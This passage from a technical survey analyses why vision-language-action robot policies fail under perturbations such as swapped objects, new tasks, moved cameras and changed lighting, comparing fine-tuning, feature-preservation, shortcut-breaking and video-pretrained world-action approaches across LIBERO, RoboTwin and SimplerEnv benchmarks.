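| GR00T-N1.7, Long | 89.0 | 88.4 | 54.6 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

The environment tests are missing because the public release lacks the necessary scene files. Zhou and colleagues say only that the effect of a new environment differed between models.

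Rewording the instruction lowers π0.5's success rate by less than one point on average, while swapping object positions and assigning new tasks each lower it by about 70 points. The new tasks are feasible, since a scripted program that knew the true object positions solved 90 of 100 episodes on the Object suite, where π0.5 solved 11%.

Even the successes on new tasks may overstate how well the policies understand instructions. Two quite different VLAs both score a little over 50% on Spatial, and GR00T-N1.7 scores close to 10% on the other three suites. A policy could get scores like these by repeating familiar motions, if those motions happened to satisfy about half of the new goals on Spatial and one in ten elsewhere, but nobody has checked whether they do.

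*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports scores for four more policies. Its π0.5 scores, averaged over the suites, are 26.8% for moved objects and 24.8% for new tasks, close to the rerun. VLA-Adapter, which has web pretraining but no robot-data pretraining, scores 90.8% with reworded instructions and 0% on every suite with moved objects. OpenVLA-OFT, whose pretraining included a million robot episodes, scores only 5.8% with moved objects, so robot data alone doesn't explain π0.5's lead. Wu and colleagues add that scores for new wording and new object appearance can overstate the ability of a policy that replays nearly the same motion. The baselines in *Grounded Action Model* (2026) also score well under those two changes, but their scores collapse under the others.

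π0.5 scores 85.7% on the layout axis of LIBERO-Plus, which seems to contradict its 27% for swapped positions here. But LIBERO-Plus only adds objects or moves the target, whereas LIBERO-PRO exchanges the target with another object, so a policy that returns to the old place finds the wrong item there.

### Familiar motions for new requests

Chen and colleagues watched 381 runs of π0.5 under altered instructions or scenes to find out what the arm does when it fails. In 52% of the runs, the arm performed the original task, in 15% another task from the training set, and in 1% a mixture. In 27% it did what the change required, or nearly did, and in 4% its behaviour was incoherent. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar.

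The instruction clearly had some effect. In 30 runs on the Goal suite with several parts of the instruction changed, the arm performed a different training task 21 times. A policy that ignored language would have kept performing the original task.

Vision also affected where the arm went. When the target moved by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. But when the researchers swapped the target with another object and shifted that object by 10 cm, the arm corrected for the shift and reached for the wrong object in all nine runs. π0.5 seems to use the instruction to pick a familiar motion and the cameras to adjust it, without checking that the object is the right one.

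In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that VLAs rely on different cues. They tested six VLAs on five Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still reached for the location used in the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 reached for the requested object's location during training, even though the object was now elsewhere. The conclusion that VLAs ignore language therefore applies to some of these models, but not to the π models, which use the instruction to recall a location.

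When the target swapped places with another object, five of the six policies closed their grippers almost exclusively at the old position. π0.5 reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes. Its backbone had evidently located the object, since its internal attention to the object's name shifted to the new position, but the arm usually went elsewhere.

The instruction can influence π0.5's commands by two routes. The image features can take up information from the instruction and pass it to the action expert, or the action expert can read the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count, the normal policy reached the moved target in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route cut this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.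 The direct route therefore adds almost nothing on standard LIBERO and lowers success once the target moves.

This suggested a correction that needs no training. Let v be the action expert's output at one flow-matching step, v_g the part of v that disappears when the main camera's features can't read the object names, and v_d the part that disappears when the action expert can't read the instruction. The corrected output is

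ṽ = v + a v_g − b v_d,

with b = 1, which removes the direct effect entirely, and a chosen to strengthen the image route. On the Object suite with swapped positions, the correction raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%. So π0.5 has a usable ability to find a named object, which its normal commands often override.

### Different requests in identical scenes

LIBERO's scenes might be a special case, so a test on another benchmark is useful. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran policies trained on RoboTwin several times from each starting scene, asking for a different object each time. A scene counts as a success only if the first object the policy moves is the requested one under every instruction, so a policy that always prefers the same object can't succeed.

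Ten policies did this in 3.9% of 1,000 trials (100 scenes for each policy). Choosing an object at random, without reading the instruction, would succeed in 16%. The policies did worse than chance because in 68% of trials they moved the same object whatever the instruction. π0.5 succeeded 8% of the time. An agent built on GPT-6, which controls the robot through software tools, followed every instruction in 44 of 50 scenes, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

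Lack of skill doesn't explain the failures, since nine of the ten policies could do at least nine of the ten related training tasks. Unfamiliar scenes don't explain them either. Li and colleagues asked six policies to pick up the blue block in RoboTwin's own training scenes. π0.5 moved it first in 15 of 20 runs, but the other five never did in 100 runs. π0.5 also followed every instruction in six of ten scenes where the objects to choose from differed in colour, so it can use some words to choose between objects.

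Pretraining on robot data made no clear difference. The six policies pretrained on robot data or on actions inferred from video succeeded in 4.8% of trials, and the four without such pretraining succeeded in 2.5%. The two groups differ in many other ways, but both success rates are far below chance.

Li and colleagues also had a vision-language agent choose the target for one policy, DM0.5, which then carried out the movement. In each of three scenes, DM0.5 alone had failed to follow every instruction in any of its ten trials. With the agent, it followed every instruction in seven, six and three of ten trials. General-purpose models can evidently interpret such requests, but the policies built on similar models don't reliably use that ability.

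### What the demonstrations leave open

Pretraining has little influence here partly because the fine-tuning data doesn't reward following the instruction. Chen and colleagues express this with conditional entropy, H(T | x), which measures how uncertain the task T remains once x is known. In LIBERO's demonstrations,

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and, except on Goal, H(T | s) ≈ 0,

where ℓ is the instruction and s is what the cameras show. Either one is enough to identify the task, and each task has nearly the same motion every time. A policy that looks up a motion by its instruction can therefore fit the demonstrations as well as one that finds the named object. Imitation learning gives it no reason to prefer the second solution. The RoboTwin block tasks leave the same gap, because each has one fixed goal and the instruction never has to distinguish between objects.

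More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of LIBERO to all of it, success with swapped positions or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success without perturbations on every suite. They then added mirrored and shifted scenes in which the same instruction requires a different motion, and trained on each original together with its altered counterpart. Average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped positions, but only from 21% to 28% on new tasks. The smaller gain makes sense, because the added scenes changed where things were but not what the instruction asked for.

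### Where pretraining does help with language

Pretrained policies have a better record on reworded instructions. PredVLA, whose controller was trained from scratch, saw its success rate fall close to zero under paraphrase alone. Sawada and Kasahara used three levels of paraphrase, from new vocabulary to new sentence structure, all of which kept the original meaning. Even the strongest level includes plain requests such as "find the salad dressing, pick it up, and then place it into the basket". The pretrained VLA-JEPA, by contrast, usually succeeded even when the mildest paraphrases were combined with five other perturbations.

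The Goal suite shows that some VLAs still follow instructions after they are reworded. With the corrected LIBERO-PRO code, π0.5 scores 94.6% on reworded Goal tasks and GR00T-N1.7 scores 93.8%, both within two points of their clean success rates. The scene doesn't reveal which Goal task to perform, so both policies must be using the instruction and coping with its new wording. OpenVLA-OFT's losses on this suite therefore don't generalize to these two models.

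It is less clear how much of this tolerance comes from web pretraining. OpenVLA-OFT also contains a pretrained language model, and the experiments that compared random with pretrained weights didn't test rewording. Some of the tolerance probably comes from robot data, since adding it raised language scores by 4 to 25 points in the matched comparisons.

The better VLAs largely behave the same when an instruction is reworded, as they should, but they mostly fail to change their behaviour when the target or the request changes. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on a real robot arm. After fine-tuning on 400 demonstrations in one layout, their policy succeeded in 40 of 40 trials under training conditions and 19 of 20 with paraphrased instructions, but in only 3 of 40 with the object in a new position. With the same number of demonstrations spread over four layouts, and training on matched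 pairs, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

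## Whether fine-tuning keeps and uses the pretrained features

When an object swapped places with another, π0.5's backbone attended to the object's new position, but the arm usually went elsewhere. A policy can therefore have the right information and not act on it, so invariant features in the backbone don't guarantee invariant behaviour.

A VLM that can answer questions about the colour of a wall must represent that colour somewhere, so some of its features can change with the light, and the action head's commands can change with them. At best, other features give the bowl's position in any light. For the policy to stay robust, fine-tuning has to preserve these position features, and the action head has to learn to rely on them.

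### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simple network that turns an input x into features Bx and outputs vᵀBx. B is pretrained, and the head v is new. If X holds the training inputs and Y the correct outputs, each training step changes B by a multiple of

v (Y − XBᵀv)ᵀ X.

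For any direction u perpendicular to all the training inputs, Xu = 0, so fine-tuning never changes Bu. It therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of unfamiliar ones. The head adapts to the changed features, so it produces wrong outputs from the unchanged ones.

Suppose x₁ is a cue to an object's position that is visible in the training light, and x₂ is a cue visible only in other light. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, so a head weight of 2 works in any light. In training, x₂ is always zero. If we train only the head, starting from zero, its weight reaches 2. If we train the head and the feature together in very small steps, the feature becomes 1.60x₁ + x₂ and the head weight 1.25. The training error is zero either way, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2. But in light where only x₂ is visible, the network with both parts trained outputs 1.25x₂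 instead of 2x₂.

Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in real image classifiers. Across ten distribution shifts, ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, averaged 85% standard accuracy and 59% shifted accuracy. Training only the head averaged 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then all the weights beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on standard accuracy and 10 on shifted accuracy, because the features change less when the head already works. The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. When either was missing, ordinary fine-tuning could do better than training only the head.

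VLAs often meet these conditions, since many get a new action head and then train on narrow demonstrations. But their developers can't simply freeze the backbone. When Lin and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL-4B and trained only a small action head, the policy succeeded at most 1% of the time on each of three benchmarks. With a larger diffusion head and the backbone still frozen, it succeeded 43.8% of the time on LIBERO's Long suite, compared with 91.8% when the backbone was trained too. The features have to change for control to work, so developers have to decide how much to let them change.

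### Signs of damage in the backbone

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on actions degrades VLAs' visual representations. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) found that features from fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0 were worse at separating the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 result is only indirect evidence about robustness, because a robot arm doesn't need to distinguish those classes.

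Lin and colleagues linked damage in the VLM to the success of the resulting policy. They gave the VLM seven kinds of extra training, including locating objects and understanding scenes from the robot's point of view. For these two, they either used LoRA or trained all the VLM's weights. MMBench and MMStar test general question answering about images. The last column shows average success on LIBERO's Long suite and RoboCasa across two action heads.

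| Extra training | MMBench | MMStar | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 62.4 | 71.4 |
| Locating objects, LoRA | 84.6 | 62.4 | 73.2 |
| Locating objects, all weights | 68.2 | 42.1 | 68.8 |
| Robot's point of view, LoRA | 81.7 | 62.7 | 72.6 |
| Robot's point of view, all weights | 68.5 | 40.3 | 67.8 |

Training all the weights taught the extra skills better than LoRA did, but it lowered both general ability and policy success. Too strong a LoRA update also lowered success. When Lin and colleagues doubled the strength of the update for locating objects, success on the Long suite fell from 95.6% to 92.7%, close to the untouched VLM's 92.4%. When the extra training used robot demonstrations, LoRA raised RoboCasa success from 49.5% to 54.0%, while training all the weights raised it to 52.0%.

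The comparison of the extra lessons may exaggerate LoRA's advantage because it used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which usually needs a lower one. Lin and colleagues also compared the two methods only in unperturbed scenes, so their results show that preserving the VLM can make a policy more successful, but not that it makes the policy more robust.

### Attempts to preserve the features

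Grover and colleagues tested a preservation method in altered scenes. It has three parts:

- **A second image encoder:** one copy stays frozen and the other adapts to robot data, and the policy receives both sets of features.
- **Actions as text:** the VLM writes each command as a string of digits, which lets it reuse what it learned about language.
- **Co-training:** half of every training batch is ordinary image and text data.

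OpenVLA and π0 were trained on demonstrations from the Google robot, starting from the VLMs, and tested on four tasks in SimplerEnv's matched and varied scenes. The varied scenes also included distractors and new camera positions.

| | Matched | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| OpenVLA with text actions and co-training | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| OpenVLA with all three parts | 78.5 | 76.6 |
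| π0 | 62.6 | 53.2 |
| π0 with all three parts | 69.2 | 59.9 |

The full method improved both policies, but no more in the varied scenes than in the matched ones. π0 gained about 7 points in each setting. OpenVLA gained 43 points in the matched scenes and 24 in the varied ones, where its baseline had oddly scored higher than in the matched scenes. These gains look like better learning of the tasks.

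The frozen encoder gives a cleaner test. Adding it to the other two parts left OpenVLA's matched score almost unchanged but raised its varied score by 3.5 points. We would expect this if freezing the encoder preserved its invariance, but the gain is small for a single training run, and performance on one of the four tasks got worse. Picking up a can is a counterexample. The two versions of π0 scored about the same in matched scenes (84.3% and 83.4%), but in varied scenes the version with preserved features scored 60.3%, against 77.0% for the baseline.

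The evidence is a little better for language. On the same task, rewording the instruction lowered the baseline's success to 42.2% and the preserved version's to 55.4%, even though only the baseline had trained on reworded instructions. But the preserved version also replaced π0's flow-matching head, so the preserved features may not explain the difference in success.

Freezing individual parts of the network gives similarly mixed results. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small VLA with two image encoders. Freezing one of them, DINOv2, raised SimplerEnv success from 13.5% to 30.5% on the four standard tasks and from 8.9% to 33.6% on altered ones. Freezing the language layers instead cut success to almost zero. More than half of the gain on the standard tasks came from moving an eggplant, where success rose from 2% to 42%, so that gain could partly be due to chance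 in one training run.

Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts that protecting the pretrained features lowers success somewhat in familiar scenes and raises it in unfamiliar ones. The robot results mostly don't show this tradeoff, since protecting the features often helps in both kinds of scene. Feature distortion may still occur in VLAs, but it isn't clearly the main reason they fail under perturbation.

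### How a policy can leave good features unused

Even if fine-tuning damages none of the pretrained features, LIBERO's demonstrations let a policy rely on irrelevant parts of the image, just as they let it look up a motion by its instruction. The wall and the arm's motion are nearly the same in every demonstration of a task, so a feature that describes the wall can predict the motion almost as well as one that gives the bowl's position. If the policy relies on the wall feature and the wall changes, its commands change too, even though the bowl feature is intact. A rule that works in training but ignores the relevant evidence is called a shortcut.

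*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional mutual information, I(d; e | s), to describe the problem. This measures how much the relevant evidence e reveals about a decision d when the shortcut cue s is already known. It is zero if the cue always agrees with the evidence in the demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't change that. It is also zero if the decision never varies. For example, if every demonstrator lifts the arm after closing the gripper, the data can't teach a policy to check that it has grasped something.

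### Reading the same backbone with different heads

If leaving pretrained features unused hurts robustness, changing only how the action head reads the backbone should affect robustness. Sun and colleagues tested this in 63 training runs with the image encoder SigLIP2 and the language model Qwen2.5. Because the backbone was always pretrained, the study can compare how well different heads use pretrained features but can't measure the benefit of having them.

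Sun and colleagues copied the last four layers of the language model into the action head. On LIBERO-Plus, this head scored 7.1 points higher than one of the same architecture that started from random weights, the gain mentioned earlier. The copied head also scored higher in all nine other matched comparisons, eight on LIBERO-Plus and one on SimplerEnv, by 0.8 to 7.8 points. The table averages the per-axis results over seven LIBERO-Plus pairs that differ in the size of their components.

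| Axis | Random head | Copied head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 97.3 | 97.8 | +0.6 |
| Background | 96.6 | 97.6 | +1.0 |
| Camera | 48.4 | 62.4 | +14.0 |
| Robot starting state | 55.7 | 61.3 | +5.6 |
| Sensor noise | 48.8 | 61.7 | +12.9 |
| Object layout | 81.2 | 82.2 | +0.9 |
| Language | 85.4 | 86.1 | +0.8 |

This average leaves out the pair behind the 7.1-point figure because the random head's per-axis scores in that pair look wrong. Their average, weighted by the size of each axis, is about 66%, but the reported total is 72.7%. The head's scores on light (74.0%) and layout (62.5%) are also far below those of the nine other versions with a random head of this kind.

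The copied head helped mainly with moved cameras and image noise. If it had helped by fitting the tasks better, it should also have helped with layout and language, where there was still room to improve. Sun and colleagues found that the copied head directs about 23% of its attention to the instruction, compared with 6% for the random one, and they expected it to handle new wording better, but the extra attention evidently didn't make the policy more tolerant of rewording.

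Sun and colleagues think the copied head starts out more compatible with the backbone, but they say their measurements don't prove it. The copied head might also protect the features, since all the weights were trainable during fine-tuning and, in Kumar and colleagues' theory, a good initial head causes less distortion. A much simpler head, which reads the language model's final features directly, scored 77.9% over five training seeds, against 79.0% for the copied head, so the random transformer head may just have been unusually bad at reading the backbone.

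A larger language model made little difference once the head could use it well.

| Parameters in the language model | Copied head | Simple head | Flow-matching head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 78.1 | 71.6 | 70.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 | 77.9 | 72.8 |
| 3 billion | 79.8 | 79.0 | 77.4 |
| 7 billion | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.4 |

Replacing the smallest language model (0.5 billion parameters) with the largest (3 billion) raised the average score on eight question-answering benchmarks from 47.1 to 56.7. With the copied head, it raised LIBERO-Plus success by only 1.7 points, which is close to the variation between seeds. This is further evidence that a more knowledgeable VLM does not automatically make a more robust policy.

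All these runs included a first stage in which the head trained on DROID with the backbone frozen. This stage resembles Kumar and colleagues' remedy but also adds robot data. For the largest model with a flow-matching head, skipping it cut LIBERO-Plus success from 77.4% to 55.8%. With the simple head, success fell only from 79.0% to 76.9%. The benefit of this robot data therefore depends heavily on the action head. Sun and colleagues write that the copied head also loses only about 2 points, but the table they cite doesn't include that head. They also don't report clean success rates without the DROID stage, so some of the 22-point loss may have occurred because the model learned the tasks less well.

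### Forcing the policy through a narrow channel

Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, developed Latent Interface Training (LIT) to limit how visual features can influence the commands. It has two stages:

1. The action head trains without images. It receives the instruction, the arm's state and the position, orientation and gripper opening that the hand should reach at the end of the action chunk, and learns to produce the movement that gets there.
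2. The images return, but the action head can see them only through 100 learned tokens that collect information from the backbone. Besides the usual action loss, training penalises errors in recovering the hand's final pose from these tokens.

The policy needs the final pose only during training. Lin, Shailesh and colleagues applied LIT to two VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, and to two world-action models. They compared each with an ordinary version that had the same pretrained backbone, a new action head and the same number of training steps. The last column estimates LIBERO-Plus success if the improvement on clean scenes carried over one-for-one in log-odds, as in earlier comparisons.

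| | Clean, ordinary | Clean, LIT | LIBERO-Plus, ordinary | LIBERO-Plus, LIT | Expected from clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 87.8 | 91.8 | 69.0 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 63.6 | 71.9 | 66.0 |
| FAST-WAM | 97.6 | 98.1 | 51.4 | 60.6 | 57.4 |
| ImageWAM | 98.1 | 98.4 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.3 |

π0.5 had the largest gain, almost 11 points, but this may mostly reflect better learning of the tasks. MolmoAct2 is a more convincing case of improved robustness, because its success rate on LIBERO-Plus is about 6 points higher than its gain on the unperturbed tasks would predict. It improved by 22 points under sensor noise, 16 with changed layouts and 9 with a moved camera, but by less than one point under changed lighting.

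The best evidence for a shortcut comes from a version of MolmoAct2 that kept every part of LIT but also let the action head read the image features directly. This extra access left clean success almost unchanged (94.3% against 94.1%) but lowered LIBERO-Plus success from 71.9% to 67.7%. There was only one run of each version, but the 4.2-point drop is about twice what seed variation would typically produce if it were as large as Sun and colleagues measured.

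On a real robot, LIT raised MolmoAct2's success under training conditions from 74.7% to 88.0% in 75 trials. In 30 trials of each change, success rose from 53.3% to 70.0% under new lighting, from 50.0% to 63.3% with distractors, and from 30.0% to 46.7% when the policy had only its top camera. These gains are about as large as the one under training conditions, so they provide little evidence of extra robustness.

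### Changing what the demonstrations reward

PerturBot keeps the policy's architecture and changes the fine-tuning data so that shortcuts stop working. Liu and colleagues added distracting objects to the wrist camera's images without blocking the target, wrote more specific instructions, and included pieces of random or failed movements labelled with what the arm actually did. They fine-tuned π0.5 on these data and had a real arm put a named object into a named container. The table gives the percentage of successes in 50 unfamiliar layouts and two percentage failure rates from separate tests of 50 trials each.

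| Fine-tuning data | Success | Chose a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| Ordinary, without wrist images | 26 | 12 | 88 |
| With wrist-view distractors | 52 | 36 | 80 |
| With all three changes | 84 | 20 | 24 |

The success rate doubled with the same pretrained weights and number of training steps, which suggests that much of π0.5's weakness on this task came from the fine-tuning data. PerturBot became more robust while still using its inputs. When the instruction named the object that had served as a distractor, it chose that object in 90% of trials, compared with 88% for ordinary fine-tuning and 48% for the policy without wrist images. When it had actually grasped an object, it still lifted it 92% of the time.

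To measure both sides of invariance at once, Liu and colleagues introduced GroundFscore. Let R be the average size of the policy's response to changes that shouldn't matter, and S the share of the required response it makes to changes that should. With both limited to between 0 and 1, the score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores its input has S = 0 and scores zero. Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised success from 30% to 48% but raised the average score only from 0.21 to 0.25. With PerturBot, success rose from 48% to 96% and the score from 0.36 to 0.66.

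In simulation, Liu and colleagues trained policies on clean RoboTwin scenes and tested them in randomised ones. Removing the wrist-view distractors from PerturBot's training lowered clean success by 0.8 points (73.4% to 72.6%) and randomised success by 8.4 points (58.2% to 49.8%). This is good evidence that the distractors improved robustness and not just fit. But RoboTwin's randomised scenes also contain clutter, so the policy may have learned to ignore the kind of change it saw in training without becoming more robust in general.

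### How much of the fragility comes from fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to do little harm to robustness against new lighting and backgrounds. Sun and colleagues trained every weight for 100,000 steps on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations, and most of their larger policies still succeeded in over 95% of variants with these changes. Their training included some image augmentation, which they don't describe, so the pretrained features may account for only part of this robustness.

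Fine-tuning and the design of the action head matter much more for moved cameras and noisy images. Sun and colleagues tested eight kinds of head with the same pretrained backbone at its standard size, and scores ranged from 27.9% to 68.3% with moved cameras and from 35.9% to 79.4% with noisy images. The backbone evidently provides information that some heads fail to use. Available information also goes unused when objects swap places, since correcting how π0.5 used its instruction more than doubled its success without any training.

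Failures from unfamiliar starting positions seem to come more from a lack of experience. None of Sun and colleagues' 63 runs scored above 71% when the starting position changed, and LIT raised scores by only 3 to 12 points. A network can't learn from captions how to move an arm from a new position, and it learns little about this from LIBERO's demonstrations, so better use of its existing features can't fully make up for that lack of experience.

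These contributions can't be divided into fixed shares, because the same weakness can often be repaired at either stage. Training on many cameras made policies more tolerant of a moved camera, whether it was done in pretraining (TBD-VLA) or in fine-tuning (Huang, Wei and colleagues). To locate the source of a failure, researchers could train a small network to predict the target's position from a policy's features in clean scenes, then test it in altered ones. If the network still located the target when the arm missed, the problem would be in the action head. If it failed on the fine-tuned features but worked on those of the original VLM, fine-tuning would have damaged the features.

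## Pretraining on video

The backbones discussed so far mostly learned from captioned images, but a policy can also start from a network trained to predict video, or from an image encoder trained without captions. Some policies of each kind score about as well on LIBERO-Plus as good VLAs, so image-text pretraining is one of several sources of robustness. Evidence is mixed on whether video pretraining helps most with moved cameras and new starting positions, as one might expect it to.

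### From predicted video to actions

A VLA models the action a_t directly from the current state h_t, as p(a_t | h_t). A world-action model also predicts what happens next. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The model can generate the next state and the action together, or it can predict the next state first and then work out which action leads there:

p(h_{t+1} | h_t) · g(a_t | h_t, h_{t+1}).

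A video generator has already learned something like the first factor from web video, so robot demonstrations are needed mainly for learning g, the inverse dynamics, which Zhang and colleagues consider the easier problem.

Cosmos Policy treats the arm's state, the action chunk and the future image as extra frames of a video and removes noise from all of them at once. LingBot-VA predicts the future before it generates the action. FastWAM learns to predict video during training but skips this step when it controls the robot, so its action head receives only the video model's features of the current frame.

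Predicting the next few frames of a video requires a network to represent where the bowl and the hand are and how the hand will move, which captioning does not. If that knowledge carries over to control, world-action models, which predict both images and actions, should do well when the arm, the target or the camera has moved. But camera moves complicate this because the predicted image has to change while the action must stay the same, as Huang and colleagues point out.

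### World-action models compared with VLAs

Zhang and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy and GE-Act on LIBERO-Plus. The FastWAM scores below come from *Robust-WAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the ΔWAM scores come from the ΔWAM paper. All four models start from pretrained video generators. GE-Act's training also included about 3,000 hours of robot data, while Cosmos Policy and FastWAM were not pretrained on robot data.

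| | Cosmos Policy | GE-Act | FastWAM | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| Light | 96.5 | 95.8 | 78.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 88.9 | 86.0 | 52.3 | 94.1 |
| Camera | 75.8 | 60.7 | 16.3 | 60.9 |
| Robot starting state | 63.3 | 77.0 | 44.4 | 96.2 |
| Sensor noise | 92.7 | 90.9 | 37.9 | 96.4 |
| Object layout | 82.2 | 80.2 | 60.5 | 58.4 |
| Language | 81.7 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 91.2 |
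| All variants | 82.2 | 80.3 | 49.7 | 82.8 |

Cosmos Policy and GE-Act perform well under new lighting and noise but less well when the camera or the arm has moved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining offers limited benefit when the geometry of the scene changes. Cosmos Policy scores 63.3% from new starting positions, no better than MINERVA, which scores 63.5% without any pretraining.

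π0.5 beats both with 85.7% overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its varied robot and web data, which they think can make up for the lack of video prediction. That is plausible, but they didn't train a π0.5 without the varied data to check.

On the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, the order reverses, with LingBot-VA scoring 74.2% across the perturbations and π0.5 scoring 58.6%. LingBot-VA is ahead under new lighting (89.0% against 49.6%) but behind when the camera moves (28.9% against 45.6%). It also succeeds more often without perturbations (92.1% against 78.4%). Adding that gap in log-odds to π0.5's perturbed score, which assumes a slope of one, would predict about 82% for LingBot-VA under perturbation. Its actual score is lower, so its lead is no evidence of extra robustness. The result also doesn't show that video models need less robot data, since LingBot-VA's pretraining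 included 16,000 hours of robot data. Cosmos Policy is a better example of a video model that needs less.

FastWAM shows that starting from a video generator isn't enough to make a policy robust. Yan and colleagues blame the compressed image format these generators use. It is trained to reconstruct pixels accurately, so it preserves details of texture and lighting that are irrelevant to controlling the arm. This can't be the whole explanation, because GE-Act uses the same kind of format and scores 95.8% under new lighting.

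Their remedy works, though. They trained the action head's features to match those that DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions, computes from future frames. This raised FastWAM's LIBERO-Plus score from 49.7% to 58.9%, with almost no change in clean success. On a real arm, purple and cyan light cut GE-Act's success from 80.0% to 57.3%. With the remedy, success was 82.7% in normal light and 80.0% in coloured light.

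Predicting video is also slow. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, π0.5 takes 63 milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions. GE-Act, the fastest world-action model they timed, takes 4.8 times as long, and LingBot-VA with its RoboTwin settings takes 83 times as long. Much of this delay is avoidable. *ZimaBlue*, a world-action model discussed below, cut its control loop time from 450 to 33 milliseconds, partly by running a small, fast network alongside the large one.

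### ΔWAM

Most of a video frame stays the same whatever the robot does, so a model can predict video well while learning little about actions. To address this, *ΔWAM* first trains the video model to predict only how future frames differ from the current one. It then uses a separate simulator model to predict what would happen under eight slight variations of the demonstrated action. The differences between the simulated futures show which parts of the future depend on the action.

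Let e be the error in the predicted change, with D entries, and let the r columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions in which the simulated futures differ. The training loss for the video part is

(λ_R / D) ‖e‖² + (λ_T / r) ‖Qᵀe‖².

The first term covers the whole future, and the second adds weight to errors in the parts that the action controls.

*ΔWAM* reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, which would beat π0.5. But weighting its per-axis scores by the official number of variants in each axis gives 82.8%, the figure in the table above, and a plain average of the seven axes gives 83.4%. Because the reported total doesn't match the per-axis scores, both warrant some caution.

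ΔWAM's 96.2% from new starting positions is the highest of any policy discussed here. It achieves this without large-scale robot pretraining, but it still relies on a lot of pretraining. The policy starts from Wan, a 5-billion-parameter video generator, and trains on another 100 hours of robot video without action labels. The simulator is a 16-billion-parameter model that was trained further on each robot, and the policy may learn from it about movements that LIBERO's demonstrations don't contain. However, leaving out the second loss term lowered the reported LIBERO-Plus score only from 87.8% to 79.0%, still far above FastWAM.

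The starting-state score also looks less impressive given the 58.4% on layout, which is 20 points below MINERVA's larger network. A policy that steers to a remembered spot on the table would show this pattern, because the target doesn't move when only the arm's starting position changes. ΔWAM scores 91.3% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, where the layout changes only add distracting objects. That fits the same explanation, though nobody has tested it directly.

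### Matched tests of video prediction

Yu and colleagues studied the effect of the training objective separately from the choice of backbone. They trained FastWAM, which uses Wan, and ImageWAM, which uses an image-editing model, in three ways: on actions alone, with the usual loss for generating future images, and with a loss for predicting a future frame's features. The third method, which they call a Just Action Model, uses future frames only during training and never generates an image. None of these policies was pretrained on robot data.

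The last column estimates LIBERO-Plus success if the gain in clean success over the actions-only version carried over one-for-one in log-odds.

| | Clean | LIBERO-Plus | Expected from clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, actions only | 95.3 | 45.6 | – |
| FastWAM, generating video | 97.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |
| FastWAM, predicting features | 98.2 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| ImageWAM, actions only | 90.2 | 61.4 | – |
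| ImageWAM, generating an image | 92.9 | 65.3 | 69.3 |
| ImageWAM, predicting features | 96.8 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

Learning about the future helps, even without generating images. But all four gains on LIBERO-Plus are slightly smaller than expected from the gains on the unperturbed tasks. By this rough measure, the extra objective makes the policies better at the tasks but no more robust than other policies that perform equally well on them.

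The future features don't have to come from a pretrained network. FastWAM scored 58.6% when it learned to predict the features of a frozen copy of Wan with random weights, and 55.6% when the copy had Wan's pretrained weights. Pretraining matters much more for the policy's own backbone. With a random backbone, clean success fell from about 97.5% to 84.4% for one kind of target and 71.2% for the other. Yu and colleagues don't report LIBERO-Plus scores for the random backbones, so this experiment can't show whether video pretraining gives invariance.

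*ViewDreamer* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It adds modules that link the camera views to a world-action model based on Wan. When these modules were untrained at the start of fine-tuning, the policy scored 46.0% on the camera axis. Starting from ViewDreamer's own pretraining as a robot world model raised this to 53.6%. Clean success stayed nearly the same (98.7% and 98.6%), so a better fit to the fine-tuning tasks can't easily explain the gain. However, the gain is modest and the final score is still low.

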